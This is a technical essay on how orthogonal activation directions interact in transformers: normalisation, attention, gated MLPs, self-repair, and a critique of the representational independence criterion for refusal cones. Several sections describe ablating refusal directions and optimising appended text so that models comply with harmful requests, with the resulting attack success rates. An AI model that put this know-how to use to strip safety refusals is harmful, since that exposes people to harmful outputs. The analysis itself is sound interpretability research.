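For a cross-effect in a particular model, the choice of inner product matters less than the choice of read-out. If we read a concept at the later layer with a vector w, the effect of a small step along v is wᵀJv, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers. This formula doesn't depend on an inner product. The steps that leave the reading unchanged to first order are those orthogonal to Jᵀw. In a purely linear network, we could compute Jᵀw once for each layer and use it for every text. In a transformer, J changes with the input, so a vector orthogonal to Jᵀw on one prompt may not be orthogonal to it on the next.

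## How do nonlinear steps couple them?

The matrix J varies with the input because a transformer has three kinds of nonlinear step: normalisation, the attention pattern, and the activation function inside each MLP. At each one, the amount of v in the stream can change what the network does with r.

### Normalisation

Most current open-weight models normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries. The root mean square is proportional to the length |x|, and we can absorb the gains into the weights of the next layer, which leaves

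y = x/|x|

The r-component of y is r·x/|x|. A small step along v leaves the numerator unchanged, because r·v = 0, but it changes the length. The resulting rate of change is

change in r·y per unit of v = −(r·x)(v·x)/|x|³

So steering along v changes the normalised r-component whenever x has a component along both directions. The formula is the same with r and v swapped, so steering along r changes the normalised v-component at the same rate.

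Suppose x has a component of 4 along r, 3 along v, and 12 along a direction orthogonal to both. Its length is 13, and its normalised r-component is 4/13, or 0.308. Ablating v shortens x to 12.65 and raises the normalised r-component to 0.316. Adding 20 along v instead lengthens x to 26.2 and lowers the normalised r-component to 0.152, about half its original value. The unnormalised r-component stays at 4 in both cases.

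A dose of 20 is large, about one and a half times the length of x. A dose one tenth the length of x, close to the lower end of the range Shi used on the Qwen model, reduces the normalised r-component by less than 3 per cent. Normalisation alone therefore couples the directions only weakly at moderate doses, unless v already makes up much of the stream.

After normalisation, the component of x along r equals the cosine similarity between x and r, so a change in cosine similarity that comes only from a change in the length of x still reaches the next layer. But the change in length rescales the components along all directions orthogonal to v, including r, by the same factor, so their proportions stay fixed. The next layer receives the same mixture of these components at a different strength, which matters most where that layer has a threshold.

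Directional ablation can only shorten the stream, so at the next normalisation it strengthens whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequence at the end of the network, where the model normalises the stream a last time and computes a logit (a score before conversion into probabilities) for each token. They consider the ablation of an attention head. Let D be the head's direct effect, meaning the part of the logit that comes straight from the head's own output, and let S and S′ be the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. If nothing else responds, then

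change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in D)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head gives S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Every other contribution grows by 2 per cent, which offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured how often the stream shrank when they replaced the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model from 2023. On the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, the stream shrank about 91 per cent of the time when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text, and every time when they substituted zeros. They suggest that parts of a model that make the same token more likely tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the total.

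### Attention scores

The previous section held the attention pattern fixed, but the pattern also depends on the stream. For each pair of positions, a head computes a score from a query at the position that receives information and a key at the position that supplies it. Up to a constant factor, and with normalisation left out,

score from i to j = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. If we add ar at position i and bv at position j, the score gains three terms:

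a (W_Q r)·(W_K xⱼ) + b (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K v) + ab (W_Q r)·(W_K v)

The last term is an interaction that depends on whether the head's query for r matches its key for v. That match has no fixed relation to the angle between r and v in the stream.

The head then turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Because the weights add up to one, raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others. Suppose a head at position i gives equal scores to two positions, A and B. Its output from A has a component of 4 along r, and its output from B has none, so with weights of one half it writes 2 along r. Suppose also that the first two terms above are zero for this head and (W_Q r)·(W_K v) = 0.5. Adding only 2r at position i, or only 2v at B, leaves the weights unchanged. Adding both raises the score of B by 2, which cuts the weight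 on A from 0.50 to 0.12 and the amount written along r from 2 to 0.48.

This kind of interaction partly cancels under a common form of steering. If we add the same vector u = ar + bv at every position, each key changes by the same W_K u, so all the scores for a given query rise or fall by the same amount. Softmax ignores a shift shared by every position. What remains is the change to the query, which is a sum of one term for r and one for v, so the two directions no longer multiply each other in the scores. They can still interact through softmax itself. This may help explain why freezing the query and key computations cost refusal steering so little in *What Drives Representation Steering?*

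The cancellation is exact only in models without normalisation or position encodings. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the shift varies with distance. The effect of ablation does not generally cancel either, because ablation removes a different amount from each position.

### Thresholds and gates in the MLP

The slope of each hidden unit in an MLP depends on the whole stream, so v can change it.

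The simplest case is a unit with a threshold, such as one that outputs max(0, r·x + v·x − 1.5). If the stream x has a component of 1 along either r or v and none along the other, the unit outputs 0. If it has a component of 1 along both, the unit outputs 0.5. When the component along r is 1, small changes in it have no effect on the output, but after adding a component of 1 along v, they change the output by the same amount.

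Most recent open-weight models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two readings of the stream. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give the formula for the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they studied:

unit k = SiLU(gateₖ·x) × (upₖ·x)

The vectors gateₖ and upₖ are the unit's two sets of input weights, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. (Their Gemma model uses a similar function instead.) If gateₖ reads v and upₖ reads r, then the v-component controls how much of the r-component gets through. With an r-component of 2, the unit outputs 7.86 when the v-component is 4 but only −0.14 when it is −4. This is nearly the product network from the first section. Each layer of the model contains thousands of such units, though most will read any given pair of directions only weakly.

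In a real gated MLP, the strength of the interaction depends on the input through the curve of SiLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a version without that curve, in which each unit is simply (gateₖ·x)(upₖ·x). Suppose we read the MLP's output along a direction w. Steps of a along r and b along v then have the interaction

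ab × the sum over k of (w·outₖ) [(gateₖ·r)(upₖ·v) + (gateₖ·v)(upₖ·r)]

where outₖ is the unit's output weights. This is exact at every dose and for every input, again without normalisation, so the weights alone determine every pairwise interaction in the layer. For instance, let a unit have w·out = 1, gate·r = 0.5, gate·v = 0.2, up·r = 0.1 and up·v = 0.4. The bracket is 0.22, and steps of 2 along r and 3 along v interact by 1.32. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear MLPs perform competitively with ordinary ones, but the widely used models keep the curved gate.

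### The second-derivative rule

A single rule covers all these cases. Let f be any number that the network computes smoothly from the stream x, such as a token's logit or the expression of some direction at a later layer. For a step of a along r and a step of b along v,

interaction = f(x + ar + bv) − f(x + ar) − f(x + bv) + f(x)

Now expand each term around x to second order, with g for the gradient of f and H for its matrix of second derivatives:

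f(x + ar + bv) ≈ f(x) + a g·r + b g·v + ½a² rᵀHr + ½b² vᵀHv + ab vᵀHr

The two separate effects contain the terms in a alone and in b alone, so those terms cancel. Only the last one survives:

interaction ≈ ab vᵀHr

The number vᵀHr is the rate at which the effect of v changes as we move along r. Like the first-order cross-effect rᵀJv, it can be nonzero even when r·v = 0, because the two vectors are multiplied through a matrix.

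The product network's output is the r-component times the v-component, so vᵀHr = 1 everywhere and the rule is exact. With components of 1 and 2, ablating r is a step of −1 and ablating v is a step of −2, so the rule gives an interaction of 2. This matches the table, where the joint effect was −2 and the separate effects added up to −4, a difference of 2.

Two directions can interact even if neither has a first-order effect. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proves that at an input where both first derivatives are zero but the cross-derivative is not, no set of gradients or small single-direction steps can reveal the cross-derivative. The product network behaves this way when both components start at zero, because changing either one alone leaves the output at zero.

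The dependence on scale that we saw in the product network also appears in the cross-derivative. If we replace f with h(f), the new cross-derivative is

h′(f) vᵀHr + h″(f) (g·r)(g·v)

The second term is the product of the two first-order effects, and it appears even when the directions do not interact on the original scale. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are −4 and two interventions each add 2, with no interaction on the log-odds scale. The probability of a refusal rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with one intervention and to 0.50 with both. The joint increase is 0.48, more than twice the sum of the separate increases, 0.20.

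In a deep network, the interaction can arise at any of the layers that make up f. If an early linear part has Jacobian J and a later part has second derivatives H₂, then vᵀHr = (Jv)ᵀH₂(Jr). The later part couples the transformed directions Jr and Jv, so a nonlinear layer can make r and v interact even if it is insensitive to both original directions.

Two directions can interact even if their cross-derivative is zero at one input. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find interacting pairs of pixels in image classifiers, but not to score the strength of the interactions. Where a network has saturated, its output is locally flat and its second derivatives shrink towards zero, even though a larger change to the same features might have a big joint effect. In the threshold unit above, all derivatives are zero when both components are zero, yet steps of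 1 along each direction interact by 0.5.

### Larger doses

For steps of any size, the interaction is ab times the average of vᵀHr over the rectangle of points x + sr + tv, where s runs from 0 to a and t from 0 to b. The small-dose rule replaces that average with the value at the corner x. A larger rectangle is more likely to include points where gates open or units saturate. In the expansion, the resulting changes in vᵀHr appear as terms in a²b, ab² and higher powers.

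First-order predictions fail in the same way. In the normalisation example, the derivative at the starting point predicts that ablating v will raise the normalised r-component to 0.324 and that adding 20 along v will lower it to 0.198. The true values are 0.316 and 0.152, so the derivative overstates the effect of ablation and understates that of addition. As more of v is added, the normalised stream approaches v, and the next layer receives almost nothing else.

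Erramilli measured this loss of accuracy in a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden random processes. A map of effects computed from gradients predicted the results of new interventions with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.943 at a dose of 5, but only 0.818 at a dose of 8. Multiplying the whole map by one fitted number raised the R² at a dose of 8 to 0.960. Most of the error therefore came from a uniform weakening of the effects, which Erramilli attributes to saturation, rather than from interactions between particular components.

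Interactions are sometimes too small to matter. Erramilli also fitted the refusal responses of Qwen-2.5-7B to combined interventions. After a similar correction, a purely additive map reached an R² of 0.983 on held-out interventions, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it. But in GPT-2 small, a pairwise term between two groups of attention heads did improve prediction. Additivity therefore has to be tested for each model, output and dose.

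Very small doses also make effects hard to measure. Erramilli's bound on the error of a measured effect includes a curvature term that grows in proportion to the dose and a noise term that grows as the dose shrinks, because a noisy difference is divided by the dose. Interactions are even harder to measure at small doses, since halving both doses cuts the interaction to about a quarter.

An ablation also has a strength, although the experimenter rarely chooses it. Ahmad and colleagues measure every intervention on a neuron on a common scale, λ, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. Setting λ = +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, λ = 0 moves it to the midpoint of its values on the two prompts, and λ = −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt. If a neuron has the value 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, then setting it to zero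 on the true statement corresponds to λ = −4. This moves the neuron two and a half times as far as swapping in the opposite value would. If the two values are 2 and −2, setting the neuron to zero moves it only to the midpoint, λ = 0.

The same holds for directional ablation. It sets the component along v to zero, even if that component is never near zero on real text, so it can change the activation a lot when the component's average is large.

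Large doses can also produce activations that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models may respond erratically to these activations because training never covered them, and that some observed effects may be uninteresting results of this mismatch. An interaction seen only at an extreme dose may be real but not show how the two directions work together on ordinary text.

### Self-repair

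After part of a network is ablated, later parts sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Self-repair makes the ablated part look less important than it was, and makes the effect of ablating one part depend on whether another is still present.

The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a few attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name. They also found backup heads that copy it when the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main name movers lowered the margin between the right name's logit and the wrong one's only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57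 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the recovery.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

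Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. It also made some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lower it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes models to learn backups. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for the effect.

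Both of those experiments used a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text, ablating individual heads in several model families. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that is not reflected in the drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

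Some of the repair came from neurons that Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases where that effect was largest. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

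Erasure can produce an interaction without any curvature. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron reads that component and subtracts 0.7 times its value, leaving the logit at 0.3.

| Ablated | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | – |
| Early component | 0 | −0.3 |
| Later neuron | 1 | +0.7 |
| Both | 0 | −0.3 |

The separate changes add up to +0.4, but the joint change is −0.3, so the interaction is −0.7. Every step in this network is linear, but the second-derivative rule excludes interactions in a linear network only when both interventions have a fixed size. Here, ablating the later neuron removes 0.7 if the early component is present and nothing if it is absent. The interaction therefore comes from an ordinary linear cross-effect, as it did when we ablated r at every layer of the sum network. For the same reason, the excess damage that Gong and colleagues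 measured in GPT-2 does not by itself show that the backups respond nonlinearly.

### Is self-repair a response to damage?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already active in the intact model, rather than switched on when the network detects a loss, as the word "repair" suggests. On their account, an ablation only reveals what those parts were already doing. In the table above, the later neuron applies the same factor of −0.7 before and after the early component is removed.

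Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the correct answer. They changed these core neurons by several different amounts and measured the contribution of other neurons and directions later in the network. If a backup component switches on in response to damage, its contribution should stay flat until the damage reaches some level and then rise, whereas a component with a standing connection to the core neurons should respond in proportion from the start.

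Most responses were nearly linear between λ = +1 and λ = −1. Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond λ = −1 the responses levelled off. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate doses show that the response is smooth, but that other smooth curves could also fit.

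The weights also partly predicted the size of the slope, which tended to be larger where the core neuron's output weights aligned with the later direction's input weights (rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 across the models). This fits the linear analysis, which implies comparing one part's output weights with another's input weights. The alignment measure covers only the direct path between the neuron and the later direction, and it does not predict whether the later direction will oppose the core or support it.

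In the models with two core neurons, a small change to both moved the later directions by more than the sum of the two separate changes, which is harder to explain with fixed slopes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron carries when they fix only one. They studied one task at one token position, and chose the later directions because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that follows the rule elsewhere could be quite different.

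The same model can also compensate through more than one route. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as the first ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M are removed one at a time, the backup response grows, while copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the score of a token the model already favours, nearly disappears. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backups' response. Those backups must therefore respond at least partly through other components, which a comparison of two sets of weights would miss.

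Compensation depends on both what an ablation removes and how much it removes. Gong and colleagues scored each head by how much its ablation effect grew after they removed the name movers. This score ranked a true backup above a non-backup head 94 per cent of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and effect on the output, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model, using random perturbations of the same size as each ablation.

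Estimates of how much normalisation contributes differ widely. Rushing and Nanda give a rough figure of around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5 per cent of the response they audited. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth. These figures measure different quantities and come from different interventions. Deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's value for the opposite one may not.

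Nearly all of this evidence is about heads, neurons and layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. Ablating a steering direction v at every layer stops later layers from restoring it, but they can still respond to its absence by writing more or less along r.

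## How was representational independence defined and measured?

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found many such directions, which raised the question of whether they act separately or all work through the same later part of the network. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues measured whether ablating one refusal direction changes how strongly a model expresses another.

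### From one refusal direction to a cone

The study finds refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by subtracting averages. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a unit vector to lower a loss. The loss is low when ablating the vector reduces refusals of harmful requests but changes responses to harmless requests little, and when adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests.

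Ablating directions found this way reduces refusal about as much as ablating the difference-in-means direction. The attack success rate measures this as the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, according to an automatic judge. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight chat model, the rate was 2.5 per cent without intervention, 78.6 per cent with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 79.9 per cent with the gradient-found direction ablated. Ablating the gradient-found direction also had smaller side effects. It lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 51.4, while ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered it to 47.8.

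Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from single directions to cones. A concept cone contains every direction we can make by adding a set of basis vectors with non-negative weights. With two basis vectors b₁ and b₂, the direction 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ lies in the cone, but 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂ does not. The weights are non-negative because every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal, and a negative weight could make one basis vector counteract another.

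The search makes the basis vectors orthogonal again after each training step so that it cannot return several near-copies of one direction. Because the experimenters imposed this orthogonality, it is not evidence of how the model organises refusal.

To test a cone, the study sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each in turn. It found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions.

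Concepts other than refusal also have cones. *From Directions to Cones* found them for the truth of factual statements, but could not give any of the basis vectors a meaningful label.

The dimension of a refusal cone is the number of orthogonal directions that can each steer refusal alone, so one direction is enough even when the cone has five dimensions. Consistent with this, Wang (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that a single direction can steer safety refusals, and that several distinct directions give comparable control. But even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably capture refusals in general contexts.

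If five orthogonal directions can each control refusal alone, they might belong to separate processes or be inputs to the same one. In the second case, ablating any of them would weaken the same later signal.

### The orthogonality test

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction r with the added constraint r·v = 0, where v is the difference-in-means direction. They then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions with no ablation, with v ablated, and with r ablated. At every layer, they recorded the cosine similarity between each direction and the residual stream at the last token position of the prompt. If the two directions were independent, ablating either one would leave the other's cosine similarity unchanged at every layer.

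The curves separated in the later layers, where ablating either r or v lowered the stream's cosine similarity with the other. An appendix repeats the test on two more models, using harmful instructions from SORRY-Bench, a larger collection, and describes the difference-in-means direction as "greatly influenced" by ablating orthogonal refusal directions.

One such pair is enough to show that orthogonality does not imply independence. But it is weak evidence of how often orthogonal directions interfere, because r was far from typical. The search selected r for its power to stop refusals, and lowering the later expression of v is one way to do that. The constraint r·v = 0 means r has no component along v, but r can still have a large component along the part of Jᵀv orthogonal to v, where Jᵀv is the gradient of v's later expression. A randomly chosen orthogonal direction would usually have only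 a small component there.

The training data may have strengthened the connection, because the search optimised every direction towards the same target responses. Wollschläger and colleagues had generated these responses by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may limit how well the directions capture fully distinct mechanisms.

### The definition

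Wollschläger and colleagues responded with a stricter criterion. Write xₗ for the stream at layer l in the unchanged model, and xₗ[−v] for the stream at the same point when the experimenter ablates v throughout. Two directions r and v are representationally independent, for a chosen set of layers L, if both of these equations hold at every layer l in L:

cos(xₗ, r) = cos(xₗ[−v], r)

cos(xₗ, v) = cos(xₗ[−r], v)

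The stream in the ablated run follows a recursive rule:

1. Start with the stream from the previous layer, which has no component along v.
2. Compute what the layer adds to that stream, and add it.
3. Remove the component along v from the sum, and pass the result to the next layer.

Each layer therefore works on a stream that has lacked v from the start. Any change in the expression of r at layer 20 accumulates from all the earlier ablations, so the criterion can detect a cross-effect but not which layer caused it.

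The number of ablations matters less than what they remove. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its fitted direction at all 80 layers of a model. The unusual mode of response fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction at all 80 layers left the counts at 19 and 23. This control shows that the procedure is harmless, but it doesn't match the amount removed, because a random direction usually carries very little of the residual stream.

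Wollschläger and colleagues say their criterion guarantees that when one direction is ablated, "no linear, non-linear, or cumulative interaction in the network" changes the expression of the other, as measured by cosine similarity. This is true only of the total effect, so a pair still passes if ablating v raises the expression of r by 0.3 through one attention head and lowers it by 0.3 through another.

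The definition also doesn't require either direction to affect behaviour. Suppose the stream never has a component along r or v. Ablating either direction then changes nothing, and the cosine similarities are zero in every run, so the pair is representationally independent. Two random directions come close to this in practice. To show that a model has two independent refusal directions, an experimenter must therefore also show that each one affects refusal.

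### Turning the definition into a loss

To search for independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises departures from the two equations:

independence loss = average over layers l in L of [ (cos(xₗ, r) − cos(xₗ[−v], r))² + (cos(xₗ, v) − cos(xₗ[−r], v))² ]

The first squared term measures how much ablating v changes the expression of the new direction r, which serves only as a read-out here. The second measures how much ablating r changes the expression of v. The same r has to do well both as a read-out and as the direction removed, even though the best read-out and the best steering vector may differ.

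Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally and stops them from cancelling across layers. Averaging is less strict than the definition, which requires equality at each layer. With 20 layers, a change of 0.1 in cosine similarity at one layer gives the same average as a change of 0.022 at every layer.

The study multiplies this loss by 200, while the three refusal terms have weights of 1, 0.2 and 1. This loss needs a large weight because squared differences between cosine similarities are small. If both cosine similarities change by 0.05 at every layer, the independence loss is only 0.005, and the weight raises it to 1. If they change by 0.01, the weighted loss is 0.04, so removing the remaining changes can lower the loss by only that much. The resulting directions should therefore be nearly, but not exactly, independent.

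The loss covers the first 90 per cent of the layers. Wollschläger and colleagues explain that applying it too close to the output overly constrains what the model can produce. Ablating r is meant to turn a refusal into an answer, which requires the final activations to change. Keeping the expression of v fixed there would rule out part of that change. So in a 30-layer model, the two directions may affect each other freely in the last three layers.

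According to the main text, the loss is applied at the last token position, but according to the appendix, it is averaged over the tokens of the harmful instruction. Ablation acts at every position, so if the loss covers only the last one, r and v can still affect each other at earlier tokens.

Training runs varied considerably, so the study trained five candidates for each new direction and kept the one with the lowest refusal score on validation prompts. It repeated this five times. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of every direction already found. Its loss added up a term for each of these pairs, so the fifth direction's loss covered five pairs. Choosing by refusal score favours candidates with a strong effect, not necessarily the most independent ones.

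### Directions that nearly meet the criterion

In Gemma 2 2B, the first direction the search found and the difference-in-means direction "barely affect each other's representation" when either is ablated. The study found further directions in several models, and ablating them gave significantly higher attack success rates than ablating random vectors. These rates were measured on JailbreakBench, which is separate from the validation prompts used to choose the best of five candidates, so that choice should not have inflated them much.

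Directions found later in the search were less effective. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that either each new direction faces more constraints, which makes the optimisation harder, or the model has only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal. The decline is consistent with both explanations. A failed search is weak evidence that no direction exists, particularly when five runs of the same search give noticeably different results.

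Requiring independence also seems to make even the first direction less effective. The first independent direction had an attack success rate of about 36 per cent in the study. If that figure is for Gemma 2 2B, like most of the surrounding experiments, it is less than half the 79.9 per cent for a direction found with gradients but without the constraint. The drop may occur because unconstrained directions work largely by lowering the later expression of v, which the new loss penalises. It could also occur because the optimisation problem is harder.

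A direction found by gradient descent might also be one that input text cannot influence. To check this, the study optimised text to append to harmful requests, partly to lower the expression of the first independent direction. The expression fell markedly, so input text can influence that direction. The model complied with 36 per cent of these requests, close to the rate when the direction was ablated. The similar rates suggest that the fall in expression caused the compliance, but the text was also optimised to make the model comply, so it may have done so in another way.

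The 2025 study therefore supports the claim that there are several directions that each affect refusal while hardly changing one another's expression. The study also ablated several of these directions together to test whether they correspond to separate mechanisms.

### Independent for which prompts, and under which intervention?

Representational independence depends on the prompts, token positions, layers and type of intervention as well as on the two vectors, so a pair that passes a test for independence in one setting can fail in another.

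The choice of prompts matters because the Jacobian J changes with the input. The independence loss used only harmful instructions. On a harmless request, different hidden units may be active and the attention heads may attend to different tokens, so v may affect r even if it had no effect during training.

Changing the intervention from ablation to addition can make a larger difference. To first order, the cross-effect on r is −(v·x) rᵀJv for ablation and α rᵀJv for addition. Suppose rᵀJv is 0.2 and the stream's component along v is only 0.5. Ablating v then lowers the expression of r by 0.1, which is easy to miss, while adding v with α = 20 raises it by 4. Ablation is therefore a weak test of the connection between two directions when the stream contains little of the ablated direction.

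The search requires each direction to produce refusals when added to harmless prompts, but the independence loss has no term for how that addition affects the other directions. Two directions that pass the independence test under ablation could still interfere when someone adds them to make a model more cautious.

The criterion also tracks a direction rather than the information the direction carries. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes (classifiers that read a quantity from the activations) and then ablated the direction each probe found. A new probe trained on the ablated activations recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, because the quantity was still present in the remaining dimensions. Similarly, a lower cosine similarity with v does not show that the model has lost whatever v represented, since the model may now carry that information along a different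 direction.

*Parasite Features* (2026), a study of spurious pathways in neural networks, calls it "non-trivial" to define when two directions operate independently. One condition it proposes is that moving along the first direction should not affect the decision boundary set by the second. This condition concerns what the network computes rather than how strongly it expresses each direction. The product network, for example, passes a dot-product test of expression but fails this condition. The paper presents its conditions as sufficient for independence but does not claim they are necessary.

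### What cosine similarity adds to the measurement

A more basic problem is that the chosen measure, cosine similarity, changes when ablation shortens the activation. The study does not discuss this effect, but a short derivation gives its size.

Let r and v be orthogonal unit vectors, and let c be the cosine similarity of x with v. The component of x along v has length |c| |x|, so ablating v leaves a stream x′ with

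|x′|² = |x|² − c²|x|² = |x|²(1 − c²)

Dividing the unchanged dot product r·x by the new length gives

cos(x′, r) = cos(x, r) / √(1 − c²)

Ablating v therefore multiplies the cosine similarity with r by 1/√(1 − c²) before any later layer processes the activation. For an activation whose cosine similarity with r is initially 0.20, the change is as follows.

| Cosine similarity with v before ablation | Factor | Cosine similarity with r after ablating v |
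|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.201 |
| 0.3 | 1.048 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 0.231 |
| 0.7 | 1.400 | 0.280 |

The factor equals 1 only when c is 0. Two exactly orthogonal directions therefore cannot have strict representational independence if the activation at the first ablated layer has a component along both, regardless of the rest of the network.

The problem also affects layers after the first ablated one. If no layer in a network responds to v, the stream at each layer after ablation is the original stream minus its component along v. The same formula then applies, with c as the original cosine similarity at that layer. The two runs will differ most in the layers where the model expresses v most strongly. A pair with no cross-effects would therefore fail the exact criterion at every layer where the stream has components along both directions.

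The discrepancy is negligible when the directions are weakly expressed, but it grows quickly as they are expressed more strongly. If the stream has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with v and 0.2 with r, a pair with no cross-effects still has a weighted independence loss of about 0.21 at that layer.

A search that minimises this loss can reduce it without removing cross-effects. It can find a direction along which the stream has a smaller component, or one with a real cross-effect that offsets the change in the stream's length. Suppose the stream has length 100, with a component of 20 along r and 30 along v. If ablating v also causes the network to write slightly less along r, so that the component along r falls to 19.04, the cosine similarity with r stays at exactly 0.20. The loss for r is then zero, although the stream's dot product with r has fallen by almost 5 per cent.

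A slight overlap between the directions has a similar effect. If r·v = ρ, ablating v gives

cos(x′, r) = (cos(x, r) − cρ) / √(1 − c²)

When an activation x has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with both directions, an overlap of about 0.02 between them leaves both similarities unchanged. In this case, directions slightly less than a right angle apart meet the cosine criterion better than orthogonal ones. The required overlap depends on the activation, so no fixed pair of directions can keep both similarities exactly unchanged on every prompt.

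Ablating one direction affects the other more when the two overlap more. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two directions in Gemma 2 9B, one for refusals of harmful requests and one for refusals of questions about the model itself. Their cosine similarity is 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. If an activation had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with each, ablating one would immediately lower its similarity with the other to 0.235, a fall of more than a fifth. The paper reports that ablating each direction selectively reduces the corresponding kind of refusal, and it does not infer independence from the angle. Ablation can have this selective effect on the output even if it also substantially changes how strongly the other direction is expressed.

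None of this undermines the orthogonality test. By itself, removing v shortens the stream, which raises its cosine similarity with r. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the similarity fall, so the later layers must have changed their output. Cosine similarity alone cannot show whether those layers wrote less along r or wrote more in other directions, which would lengthen the stream and lower the cosine similarity even with r·x unchanged.

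### What a dot-product version would change

Replacing the cosine similarities with dot products gives a criterion with a simpler interpretation:

r·xₗ = r·xₗ[−v] and v·xₗ = v·xₗ[−r], at every layer l in L

At the first ablated layer, the dot product with r becomes r·x − ρ(v·x), which is unchanged only if r and v are orthogonal or the stream has no component along v. So when the stream does have a component along v, this version requires r and v to be orthogonal, and any later difference must come from what the layers write. The hypothetical network whose layers ignore v would now pass, as it should.

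Dot products have a drawback of their own, since they grow with the length of the stream. If the stream is 50 long at one layer and 200 long at another, the same proportional change is four times as large at the second, and sixteen times as large once squared. An average over layers would then mostly reflect the layers with the longest streams. Dividing by the length of the stream in the unchanged model avoids this:

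scaled cross-effect at layer l = (r·xₗ[−v] − r·xₗ) / |xₗ|

Both dot products are now divided by the same number, so losing the v-component cannot by itself produce a difference, and the results can be compared across layers.

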